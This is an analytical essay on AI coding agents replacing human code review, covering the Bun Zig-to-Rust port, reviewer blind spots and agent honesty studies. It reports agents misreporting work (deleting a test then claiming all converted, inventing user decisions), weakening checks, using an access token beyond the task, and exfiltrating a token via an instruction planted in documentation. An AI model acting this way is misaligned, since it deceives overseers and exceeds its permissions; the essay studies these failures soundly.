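*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that set out to build a product without writing any code by hand, and soon stopped requiring anyone to read the code. Three engineers, later seven, directed OpenAI's Codex agents for five months. The agents wrote about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI's employees have used the product.

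The average pull request added about 670 lines, and each engineer was responsible for 3.5 pull requests a day. At 400 lines an hour, an engineer would have needed almost six hours a day to read them all, which was possible but would have left little time for other work.

Agents took over most of the review. Codex checks its own change, asks other agents to review it and keeps revising until they all approve. It can often merge the change as well. The team also made it possible for Codex to start the application, click through it in a browser, read the logs, and record one video of a bug and another of the fix.

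To keep the design coherent, the engineers divided each area of the product into fixed layers and decided which layers may depend on which. Linters, programs that check source code against rules without running it, reject any code that has a forbidden dependency. The team includes repair instructions for the agent in the linters' error messages.

At first the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". The engineers then wrote down their preferences as "golden principles". Background agents now look for code that departs from them and propose small corrections, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

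The engineers also tried a single long rulebook, but it left the agents less room for the task itself, and its rules went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents. The long rulebook for the Bun port had less time to become outdated because it was needed for only 11 days.

People at OpenAI stopped reading the code, but they still decide what to build, turn users' complaints into criteria for accepting a change, and check the results. Checking the product will catch a wrong total on a screen. It is much less likely to catch a program that discards duplicate refund requests, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

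Lopopolo's account comes from a company that sells Codex, and it doesn't give the number of errors that users found. He says the team doesn't yet know how well the design of such a program stays coherent over years. Comprehension debt should cause its harm over years too, so we can learn little about it from five months of success.

Others would like to rely less on human review. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, Laycock (2026) suggests that companies have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) says that it isn't safe to stop reading code, but his rule for his own projects is to read none of it, which forces him to build tests, guardrails and monitoring that could replace reading.

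### A reviewer that sees only the change

The Bun port kept its AI reviewers separate from the writers of the code. The reviewers' only job was to find faults, which Sumner calls adversarial review.

Each reviewer worked in its own context (the text a model can see when it answers). The writer's context held the Zig original, the plan for the port and the writer's own reasoning. In the examples Sumner gives, the reviewer's context held only the diff (the lines the change added and removed) and an instruction to assume the code was wrong, so the writer's reasoning couldn't influence the review. Sumner compares this to human teams, where an author who is eager to merge is a poor judge of whether the code is ready.

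One of the mistakes that the reviewers caught was in the part of Bun that starts other programs. Bun exchanges data with those programs through pipes, and it uses a C library called libuv to close a pipe that it no longer needs. The agent's code compiled and looked reasonable, but it would have gone wrong like this:

1. Bun asks libuv to close the pipe. libuv keeps the pipe's address in memory and puts off the actual closing until the next turn of the event loop.
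2. The block of Rust code ends. Rust automatically releases the memory that belongs to the block's variables, including the pipe.
3. On the next turn, libuv goes to the old address, where Bun may by now be keeping something else.
4. libuv then calls a function that releases the same memory again.

Mistakes like these can crash a program or corrupt its data, and they were the main reason for leaving Zig. Rust's compiler didn't catch this one because it can't check what a C library does with an address. Translating the code faithfully may have made the mistake more likely, since Zig never releases memory automatically and the same steps would have been harmless there. The reviewer worked this out from the diff. The fix was a single call that stops Rust from releasing the memory automatically, so that only libuv's closing step releases it.

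This is impressive, and a tired human reader could easily have missed the problem. But the reviewer didn't need to know what Sumner wanted, because no owner wants a program to release the same memory twice. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't tell that the shop manager wants to hold back both customers with the same number. It needs the spec for that, and if the manager left the point out, the reviewer will miss it too, as Krentsel and colleagues warn, just like the writer.

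### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether it misses the same things as the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI reviewer catches 700 of every 1,000 mistakes. If a second one errs independently, it catches 70% of the remaining 300, and together they find 910. For n independent reviewers that each catch a share p of the mistakes, the share that at least one of them catches is

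1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Now suppose this model can't detect 250 of the 1,000 mistakes, perhaps because it misinterprets a feature of the language or because the spec doesn't cover them. The first reviewer still finds 700, all among the other 750. Only 50 detectable mistakes remain for the second reviewer, which finds about 47.

| Number of AI reviewers | Mistakes found if errors are independent | Mistakes found if 250 are invisible to all |
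|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 2 | 910 | 747 |
| 3 | 973 | 750 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 750 |

The team can't discover the blind spot by comparing the reviewers' lists. A common way to estimate the total number of mistakes is to multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the number of mistakes that appear on both. With independent reviewers, the lists share 490 mistakes and the method gives the correct total of 1,000. The blind spot raises the overlap to about 653 and lowers the estimate to 750, so the team would conclude that it had found almost every mistake.

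A weak reviewer who misses different mistakes can find more of the remaining ones than another strong reviewer of the same kind. In the second case, 253 mistakes remain after two AI reviewers. A person who catches only 30% of mistakes, but whose misses are independent of the model's, would find about 76 of them, which is more than the second AI reviewer added. A different company's model may help for the same reason. Codex, for example, found wrong values in the tests that Claude had written for SkyWalking.

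The published figures are not enough to tell which column better matches the Bun port. Its reviewers caught many mistakes, but every reviewer was an instance of Claude, and 19 known regressions got past them.

### When a model reviews its own code

Separate contexts do remove one source of shared error. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models to see whether they judge their own actions too favorably. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a real programming issue and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. In some runs, a user presented the patch to the model in a fresh conversation. In others, the model rated the patch later in the conversation where it had written it, or in the same response.

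The researchers ran each project's tests to find out which patches worked. They then calculated how often a working patch got a higher rating than a failing one. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Where the model rated its own patch | Score |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 |
| Same response | 0.89 |

The scores dropped mainly because the models gave higher ratings to patches that didn't work. When a model rated another model's code in the follow-up format, the score stayed at 0.99. A team that tests its AI reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code would therefore miss the problem and get worse reviews in real use.

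The effect was larger in some safety tests. Khullar and colleagues used planted code comments to urge the model to write insecure code, and kept the patches where it did. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if the patch was part of its own earlier conversation. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

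The bias came mainly from the code appearing in the model's own part of the conversation, so starting a new conversation removes most of it. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Giving the model more time to reason didn't reliably reduce the bias. The experiments used short tasks and models from 2024 and 2025, and Khullar and colleagues don't know how large the bias is in long projects.

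Many companies may be making this mistake. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organizations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and the results don't show how many of those reviews start from a fresh context. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones.

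A score of 0.99 in a fresh conversation measures how well a model predicts the results of tests that the team could run itself, so it is not strong evidence for AI reviewers. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about half of the pull requests that had passed such tests, and an AI reviewer could score 0.99 without noticing any of the problems the maintainers saw.

### Judgments that no test can settle

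Clean code and hasty code may pass the same tests, with the difference appearing only when someone has to change the code. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can foresee such differences. They searched records of agents working on software and machine-learning research for points where the work could have gone two ways and the record showed which was better. They then gave models the task and the record up to that point, and asked them to choose between the two.

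A model had to give the right answer with the options in both orders to count as correct, so guessing would score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. On average, the models got 62% right when a decisive fact was already in the record, but only 21% when the answer depended on work that nobody had done yet. Allowing more time for reasoning made almost no difference.

Human reviewers might not do much better on those last questions, since the evidence doesn't exist at the time of the choice. Models can also improve. Pan and colleagues trained one model on the reasoning of another that had been given the outcome of each case. The trained model then made better decisions on new tasks and completed more of them.

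Some judgments have no later result to learn from, or the result comes too late to be useful. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one such judgment, deciding which of two AI safety research proposals is more worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

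Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between models and people is harder to attribute to chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence of one cause. When two proposals address the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how well each one answers it. A code reviewer with that habit would approve a program that follows the spec closely and overlook that the spec describes something not worth having.

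A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance in *TASTE*. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web.

The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they talked to each other, which is a problem for anyone who wants to hire human readers to replace AI ones. Some had misread a proposal, and others disagreed about what would work. For software, the opinion of the person who ordered it is what matters, and an experienced engineer who reads every line may still misjudge what that person would say.

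## Whether passing every check means the result is right

Nobody had read all of the new Bun's code when Sumner merged it, so its later history is good evidence of how far checks can replace reading the code. It had passed every test, but by July 8 Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which his team had fixed.

The tests, as the team ran them, can't have caught any of the 19 errors, because the agents kept working until every test passed. The old code made these requirements part of the spec, but they were *written but not tested*, in the terms used for the billing program. A larger suite would have left fewer such errors. But the errors that remain after any suite are the ones it misses, so nobody can use the number of tests to work out how many there are.

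### Four of the nineteen

Sumner explains four of the regressions with the code beside them.

The first broke a Bun feature that refreshes the browser when a web developer changes one of a site's files. Bun keeps a record of these files, and one line of the old code both added a file to the record and checked that it was in the right place. That line used Zig's `assert`, which runs the code inside it in every version of the program. The agents translated it as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which works the same way in the debug builds that programmers use for testing. In the release builds that users get, Rust deletes the whole line. This removed the check, as intended, but also the step that added the file, so some React projects stopped refreshing and showed an error instead.

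The second concerns damaged text files. UTF-16, a common way to store text, uses bytes in pairs, so a file with an odd number of bytes has one left over. The old Bun ignored the leftover byte. The Rust function that replaced this code stops the whole program instead, so Bun crashed on files it used to read. The team went back to ignoring the last byte.

The third is the placeholder number that slipped past the ban on stubs. Bun keeps a list of the long file names it comes across. The list starts with room for 8,192 names and grows in blocks, each of which held 2,048 names in the old version. In the new version, an agent wrote 64 as a stand-in, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. The later phase never did. Sumner's figures imply that the list can use 4,095 blocks, which gives these limits:

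old: 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 names

new: 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 names

Real projects reached the lower limit, which exposed a second mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The program tried to use one more block than the list had room for. Rust checks every position in a list before using it, so Bun stopped. On macOS and Linux, the old Bun ran without such checks and would have written into memory that belonged to something else.

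The fourth put a stray letter on the screen. Bun's messages contain colour markers such as `<r>`, which means "back to normal", and Bun replaces them with terminal codes. In Zig this happened at compile time, when the message was still a template with a gap for the package name. The Rust function searched the finished message for markers, including the name. One command prints package names as clickable links, and the code that ends a link finishes with a backslash. When `<r>` followed that backslash, Bun didn't recognise the marker and printed its letter, so the package oxfmt appeared as "oxfmtr".

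### Code that looks the same and does something else

Sumner says most of the 19 came from code that is "syntactically identical in both languages but semantically different". The assertion is the clearest example. The odd byte and the colour markers also fit, since each involves a call in the new code that looks much like the one it replaced.

The method that produced the port is poorly suited to catching this kind of mistake. Comparing the Rust and the Zig side by side makes a missing line easy to spot, but the two assertions appear to match, and a closer copy makes the match more convincing. To catch the error, a reviewer has to check what each line does in its own language. A new rule in PORTING.md could prevent the error everywhere, but somebody has to discover the difference first, and in these cases that happened after the merge.

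The 64 has a simpler explanation. As the rulebook required, the agent had noted in the code that the number was wrong. The merged code contained thousands of such notes, and nobody had dealt with this one.

### Undefined behaviour in safe code

No ordinary test could confirm or refute another complaint about the port. Rust promises that code outside blocks marked "unsafe" can't cause undefined behaviour. A program has undefined behaviour if it breaks a rule that the compiler relies on. It may then crash or corrupt data, or it may work perfectly until someone upgrades the compiler. Rust's promise holds only if each unsafe block is written so that no safe code can misuse it. The complaint is that Bun's code doesn't meet this condition, so a programmer could write only safe Rust, call one of Bun's functions and still cause undefined behaviour.

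Bun largely concedes this in its own audit, which it published on May 21, a week after the merge, and labels as AI-generated (Bun, 2026). The audit counts 13,365 unsafe blocks and sets out an eight-step plan to reduce them. The first step repairs "safe functions that are wrong today" and doesn't change the count. The other seven would turn about 9,300 blocks into safe code. About 4,000 would remain unsafe, many of them because Bun has to call C and C++ libraries, which Rust can't check.

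The audit counts a repair only if safe code cannot cause undefined behaviour in a release build. A check that exists only in debug builds therefore doesn't count, and neither does wrapping the unsafe code in a function that hides the problem. For patterns that required judging each block, two classifiers worked independently, and an adjudicator settled their disagreements by checking the code. According to the audit, figures are less reliable where the two classifiers often disagreed.

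One of the two most common patterns converts shared access to an object into exclusive access. Rust's compiler relies on that access really being exclusive. Zig has no such requirement, so the same steps could be harmless in the old Bun and cause undefined behavior in the new one. In the 23 places where the compiled port kept using an outdated value, the cause was access wrongly declared exclusive.

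Sumner replied in July that 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line and that there will be fewer blocks as the team rewrites the port in more natural Rust. He also notes that Zig had no "unsafe" keyword to search for. That's a fair point, because the old Bun contained the same calls into C libraries and nobody could list them with one command. Since the merge, the team has completed 11 rounds of AI security review. It runs a growing part of the code under Miri, a tool that executes Rust step by step and reports undefined behaviour. It has also tested Bun's parsers, the parts that read files such as JavaScript and JSON, on 100 billion machine-generated inputs and made about 15 fixes as a result.

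About 13,000 unsafe keywords remained in July, so most of the clean-up was still to come. But that count can't show whether the team had repaired the wrong functions, which was the audit's first and most urgent step, because such a repair need not remove a keyword. A better measure is the number of safe functions that are still wrong, which Sumner's July account doesn't include.

### Bun 1.4 and its point releases

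Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on August 20. The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), list more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 newly passing tests from the test suite of Node.js, the program Bun is meant to replace. Both figures count changes since Bun 1.3, which was written in Zig, so they don't measure the port to Rust.

Sumner's July post has a more useful figure: by then, the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were still reproducible in the last Zig release. In one of them, Bun leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used it to build a project. After 2,000 builds, the old version held 6.7 GB of memory and the new one 0.6 GB. For the person who ordered the port to get rid of memory errors, this is a success. It also supports Kelley's doubt about the tests, because at least 128 bugs had got past the same kind of test suite in the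 last Zig release.

A few fixes in the notes for 1.4 look like repairs to the port. Some error messages from the package installer showed a raw `<r>` in the middle of a sentence, which is the colour marker problem in another place. Bun's code for WebSocket connections, which websites use for live updates, had started throwing away a small block of memory after every message that arrived in pieces, and now keeps it "as in 1.3". For most fixes, the notes don't identify whether the fault came from the port, other work since 1.3 or the old code, so a reader can't use them to update the count of 19.

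Other changes were deliberate, although they look the same to a user whose program has just stopped working. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese programmer's account of moving two small programs to the new version, reports four breakages found by running the same code on Bun 1.3.14 and 1.4.4.

| What the program used | Bun 1.3.14 | Bun 1.4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| `res.writeHeader()`, an old way to start a reply to a browser | works | error, the function is gone |
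| One read from a paused stream of data | returns everything that is waiting | returns only the first piece |
| Text from a C library | comes with its memory address | plain text without an address |
| A settings file with unquoted text | Bun accepts it | Bun refuses to start |

エンジニアノート treats all four as behaviour changes that users have to adapt to, and refers readers to the list of breaking changes in the release notes. The first follows from Bun's decision to match Node.js 26, which no longer has the function. The second is the most dangerous, because a program that reads once and assumes it has everything now loses the rest of the data without an error.

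A differential test between the old and new Bun would flag all four but couldn't distinguish them from mistakes. As a partial solution, Bun's team has a Claude session continuously compare the preview version's output with that of Bun 1.3.14 and Node.js. When the preview differs from the old Bun, the change is probably an improvement if it matches Node.js and probably a mistake if it doesn't. For features that exist only in Bun, such as its settings file, Node.js has no equivalent to compare against, so someone has to know what the team wanted.

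In October, *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) announced 166 more fixes and a new type checker, a tool that finds mismatched kinds of data in TypeScript programs before they run. It is a port of Microsoft's checker and passes all 51,210 official conformance tests, but Sumner writes that for something this complex, "conformance tests aren't enough". The team therefore deliberately misconfigured 72 popular projects, for instance by leaving out files they depend on, and required both checkers to report the same errors, matching in file, line, column and code. Broken projects produce combinations that nobody planned, which a conformance suite mostly lacks.

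### A game that ran on the wrong code

Bun's agents had an unusually good test suite from the start. Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes a project without one. Over three months, he and several others used Claude and Codex agents to decompile an old first-person shooter, reconstructing readable source code from the finished program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* (2009).

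In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, and the source was very readable, so the team believed the work was good. On closer inspection, the team found that much of it was wrong. Agents had mistaken the types and layout of data, invented logic, and removed logic they considered unnecessary. The original game reads its settings directly from memory, but the agents had replaced this with a lookup table that was orders of magnitude slower.

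The reviewer could compare the new version with the original game, but the team also wanted it to be modern and portable, so a difference might be a mistake or an improvement, and nobody had defined "correct". When a worker left a comment justifying a difference, the reviewer tended to accept it without checking the original. Sumner had told his reviewers to treat a long justification as a sign of bad code, and this case suggests he was right.

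Heumann then decided that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check of whether each reconstructed function does the same as the original. According to Tom's Hardware, 83% of the functions now match the original byte for byte. A matching function does what the original did, even on inputs that no tester would think of. The other 17% may be right or wrong, because different code can do the same thing.

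Matching the original is about as strong as a check can be, but it fits only part of what the team first wanted. The team also wanted to modernise the game, and a function with a repaired security hole no longer matches the original. The team put off the modernisation and focused on reproducing the game as it was, a goal a machine could check.

### What happens when agents build on agents' code

Two controlled studies examine whether code that passes its tests still causes trouble later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a method called CodeThread. They took real programming tasks and deleted the bodies of the functions involved. An agent wrote new ones, and the researchers kept only versions that passed all the existing tests. An agent then did the original task twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent's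 code.

Testing four models on four benchmarks gave 16 comparisons. In 12 of them, the agent solved fewer tasks when it built on agent code than when it built on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. In three comparisons, the agent did better on agent code. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human code 64% of the time.

Standard measures of complexity and length in the rewritten functions didn't explain the gap. How the agent's code handled bad input was a better clue. It might continue with an empty value where the human version raised an error, or reject input that the human version accepted. When the versions differed in these ways, the odds that only the human-based attempt would succeed were 1.83 times as high. Both versions had passed the tests because the tests didn't include those inputs.

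The effect is modest. An AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to these differences, and the researchers couldn't explain most of the rest. The models date from 2025 and early 2026. They may also have seen the human code in training, which would make that code easier for them to build on regardless of its quality.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents through three consecutive tasks taken from the history of 50 Python projects. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, runs each later task twice, starting once from the code as the developers left it and once from the code as the agent itself left it. Hidden tests check the new task and all the earlier ones. Five coding systems, each tested with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

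When agents started from the developers' code, every earlier test passed, so the agents caused any failures of those tests afterwards. On average, they solved about 46% of the later tasks, but only 34% without breaking an earlier test. So roughly one in four of their successful changes broke something that had worked. A person who looked only at the tests for the new request would have accepted those changes too.

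Agents that started from their own earlier code solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks, and they solved only 20% without an earlier test failing. In 68% of cases, the code they started from already failed an earlier test, often because the agent had never solved the earlier task. Only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing, which isn't surprising because the agents couldn't see the tests and nobody had asked them to fix old failures.

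A narrow change can cause trouble later. In one example, Claude Code had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developers had redefined the outdated terms once for the whole file, but the agent rewrote only the places the task used. A later task succeeded on the developers' version and failed on the agent's.

When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. After removing tasks that the earlier work had already solved, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code than on the developers', and the margin of error rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. This supports Anthropic's and Sumner's view, because it suggests that an agent that keeps all the old tests passing leaves a sound base for the next one.

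SWE-Maintain's result is hard to reconcile with CodeThread's, where the agents' code also passed the earlier tests but still caused more failures for the next agent. SWE-Maintain used newer models, which may write better code. Its tasks were also small, with a median of 17 changed lines, and CodeThread found its largest drop on a benchmark of bigger changes. Both studies measure whether the next agent passes its tests, but a user may care about behaviour that neither set of tests covers.

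### Few errors, or few that anyone noticed

Nineteen regressions in 1,009,272 lines is about one per 53,000 lines. Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version on June 17, about five weeks after the merge. Sumner says "barely anyone noticed" except that it started faster on Linux. Prisma, a database company, tested the port on memory leaks and a connection failure that had troubled it before, and found both gone. If the port had been full of common errors, users like these would have run into them. I think this is strong evidence that, in ordinary use, the new Bun does what its owner wanted.

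The evidence about rare errors is much weaker. Sumner counted the 19 regressions six weeks before the stable release, when most users were still on the Zig version. The four he describes were all easy to see: two crashes, an error message and a misspelt name. A wrong answer that looks plausible can stay hidden for years. The notes for Bun 1.4 mention a bug that dated from December 2023, long before the port, and lasted about two and a half years. A function that should return the contents of a built file could return a short label instead.

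Some invented numbers show how much depends on the number of users. Suppose that an error affects one project in 100,000 and that one affected user in 20 reports it. Each project then has a one in 2,000,000 chance of producing a report. If n projects use the new version, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)ⁿ

That is about 0.5% with 10,000 projects on the preview version, and over 99% with 10 million projects on a stable release. One would therefore expect a short list of known regressions before a release whether there are five rare errors or 500.

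A list of every port error found since August, with its date and how it was found, would help show how many remain. If new errors became rarer while the number of users grew, few are probably left. The best evidence would come from running the last Zig version and the first Rust version on a random sample of real projects, and having people who know Bun sort the differences into port errors, fixes to old bugs and deliberate changes. If 3,000 projects showed no port error, we could be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than about one project in 1,000, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. The result would cover only what those projects do during the test.

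Engineers porting Bun by hand would have made mistakes too. Nobody has published a count of regressions from a manual port of similar size, sorted in the same way, so we can't tell whether 19 regressions is more or fewer than they would have caused.

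## Whether agents say so when they depart from the specification

The agent that wrote 64 as a stand-in during the Bun port noted this in a comment, and anyone who read it could have corrected the number in a minute. A person who hears about a departure from the spec can accept it, reject it or change the spec. If nobody tells them, the agent has made that decision without their knowledge.

Counting departures is therefore a poor way to compare agents. Suppose one agent departs from the billing program's spec 20 times and lists every case. The shop manager can review the list in an hour and 40 minutes, at five minutes per case, and then get what they want on all 20 points. Another agent departs only once, but it cuts customer lists off at 10,000 entries without saying so, and some customers will never get a bill.

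Learning of a departure from the specification helps less if it's too late to undo. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) planted an instruction in a project's documentation to send an access token, a kind of password, to an address unrelated to the task. One agent sent the token, then explained in its final message why the instruction looked questionable. The token was fake, but the owner of a real one would have learned of the problem only after the agent had sent it.

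### Flagged, buried, silent and denied

A departure is *flagged* if it appears in the report that the person reads. In another of Dhuri's tests, Claude Code was asked to write two functions in a project where one file recommended a software package that didn't exist. Claude Code began its final message by saying that it hadn't written the functions, and it asked for a decision.

Bun's placeholder was *buried*, because the agent disclosed it only in a code comment.

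A departure is *silent* if the agent doesn't mention it anywhere. Dhuri left a powerful access token in a file that the agents didn't need for their task. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent running a DeepSeek model, used the token in nine runs and left this out of its final message in three of them.

An agent can also *deny* the departure by reporting the opposite of what it did. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a project's integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent deleted one test that it couldn't convert. "There's one test that I removed," it noted in its reasoning, adding that most of the core functionality was intact. It then told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a green tick, and listed 16 converted tests from the same file.

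After a silent departure, the user can still ask whether every test survived. This agent had already answered that question, wrongly.

These labels apply whether or not the agent intends to mislead. An agent can deny a departure because it believes it has finished, as may have happened in the Angular experiment when agents described unfinished libraries as complete. The remedy depends on whether the agent knew about the departure, because a team can require an agent to write down what it knows but not what it never noticed.

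### Transluce's count

Zhang works at Transluce, a lab that studies how AI systems behave. Its researchers examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own work. They looked for overselling, which they define as messages that would lead a user who read nothing else to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the agent's own records showed. An agent that admits it couldn't test something isn't overselling, provided it names the specific thing.

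Claude Fable drafted detailed rules for recognising this. Zhang's team tried them on 100 random sessions, compared the verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand, and rewrote the rules. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue the agent's side in every case flagged as severe, and revised the rules again after reviewing the disagreements. Claude Opus 5 was the judge. A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. Honest mistakes did not count as severe.

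Opus 5 found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own. Zhang's headline figure of around 2% is therefore the rate for the public sessions. Together the two sets contain about 90 cases in 8,415 sessions, or 1.1%. The difference between the two rates could come from the users, the tasks or the models, so either rate may not apply to another team's project.

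The count could be too low or too high. Zhang's team found omissions harder to detect than false statements, because the judge had to check the whole session for something that wasn't there. They also called a case severe only if the record of the session proved it. Both would lead to an undercount, especially of silent departures. On the other hand, the judge assessed each session at its worst moment, so a false claim counted even if the agent corrected it three messages later. The count therefore includes some users who ended up with accurate information.

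One severe case is more worrying for intent than the deleted test. A user started a planning session in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and save the answers in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 answers came back empty. Each time, the agent reasoned that the user had chosen a particular option. It saved a dozen product decisions to the file and presented them under the heading "Decisions Captured".

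The user was confused and asked where the answers had come from, and the agent admitted to making them up. If the user had said nothing, later agents would have built what the file described, and tests written from it would have passed. Asking the user is supposed to fix an incomplete spec, but in this case it produced a false record of what the user wanted.

Zhang's team also looked for agents that weakened or skipped a check on their own work without permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of the public sessions. Almost half of these cases came from one user's sessions, which had unusually explicit rules about review. Agents often justified their actions to themselves as pragmatic, particularly if they thought the change was small.

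### A thousand summaries

Suppose a project takes 1,000 sessions and 2% of them end in a severely misleading report. The expected number is

1,000 × 0.02 = 20

If the sessions are independent, the number would usually fall between 11 and 29 by chance alone. At the rate for Transluce's own sessions, the project would have about one.

A manager who reads all 1,000 summaries, at two minutes each, spends 33 hours and still cannot recognise the 20, because a false report of success looks the same as a true one. The manager also learns nothing about silent departures, which this figure mostly leaves out.

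The manager could instead pick 100 sessions at random and compare each agent's report with what the agent did. That would find two of the 20 bad reports on average, with about a 12% chance of finding none. Spot checks can show that a project has a problem, but they miss most of the bad reports.

An AI judge like Transluce's could read every session and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it catches 80% of the misleading reports and wrongly flags 3% of the accurate ones. It would flag 16 of the 20 misleading reports and about 29 of the 980 accurate ones. The person would examine about 45 sessions instead of 1,000, but would miss four misleading reports. This seems a good use of a model because the task is only to compare a claim with a record, which doesn't require knowing what the manager wants.

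### When the agent doesn't notice

The agent that deleted a test had written down the truth in its reasoning. In other cases, an agent may have nothing to disclose because it thinks the work is complete. The developers behind the GitHub account rankonelabs ran into this in Oakridge, their own production program. During a big refactor, which reorganises code without changing its behaviour, an agent reported that a migration was finished, but the developers later found old code that the migration had missed.

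*Agent Refactor Reporting*, by assay, tested for this using finished refactors of Oakridge, each with one check on the program's behaviour removed. An agent received the code and the log of the session that had supposedly written it and signed it off. A hidden test failed until the agent put the check back.

| Change the agent had to verify | Sessions in which it restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new files | 36 of 36 |
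| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
| A rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| A 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |

The agents often reported the work as complete when the check was still missing. In another case, a real refactor that moved and reshaped code, the agents could not make a correct repair because the experiment limited which files they could edit. They could still have reported that something was missing, but 10 of the 11 sessions ended with a verdict of "complete".

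This study is small, with 149 sessions, all on the code of the company that ran it. The 74 sessions on the largest rewrite covered 12 models but only three omissions, so they are good evidence about that rewrite and weak evidence about others. One omission was a fix that the old program had never contained, and no agent restored it in 23 attempts.

The developers suggest that agents notice a missing check when they can match old checks to the new code one by one, though they say the sessions don't separate this from other possible causes. If they are right, that supports Sumner's decision to make the Rust version of Bun follow the Zig version file by file. When a project changes the structure, as Krieger's did, a reviewer can match much less of the old code to the new, so the owner learns little from an agent's report that the work is "complete", even if the agent is honest.

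### An added requirement and a report of success

Dhuri, an independent researcher, compared agents' reports with the record on much smaller programs. The experiment mainly tested whether agents follow a rulebook, a file of 278 words. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked through three tasks in each of up to 20 small web applications, with no file, with the rulebook, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri had written hidden tests from the task descriptions before any agent started.

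With or without the file, the agents wrote no bugs of the kinds Dhuri checked for, so the file could not reduce them. The share of hidden tests passed changed by less than 2.5 percentage points for three of the agents, but fell from 99% to 68% for Codex CLI.

The cause was a rule meant for operations such as payments. It required each request to carry a unique key if a program might receive the same request twice, so that the program could recognise the repeat and not charge a customer again. Another rule was to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI made the program require a key for requests where the task hadn't mentioned one. The hidden tests didn't send any keys, so the program rejected their requests.

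In 11 of its 36 steps with the rulebook, Codex CLI reported the task complete, with all tests passing, although the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. The 11 steps came from four applications, and in each one the first message disclosed that requests now needed a key. The tests Codex CLI had written itself did pass. Dhuri points out that the rulebook also told agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous, which makes Codex CLI's choice defensible.

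The owner could have spotted the departure by reading the message closely, and objected after the first task. If the owner had stopped reading at "All 17 tests pass", the agent would have built two more tasks on a requirement that nobody wanted.

Apart from these 11, the reports were fairly accurate. Agents working without the rulebook claimed completion 137 times, and in each case the program passed at least half of the hidden tests. That is a lenient standard, since a program could fail four tests of eight and still meet it. But in all 288 steps where Dhuri could read the commands, the agent had run the tests before writing its report. Agents seem to report reliably when the program is about a hundred lines long and the task is clearly described. The failures in the assay study occurred on rewrites many times that size.

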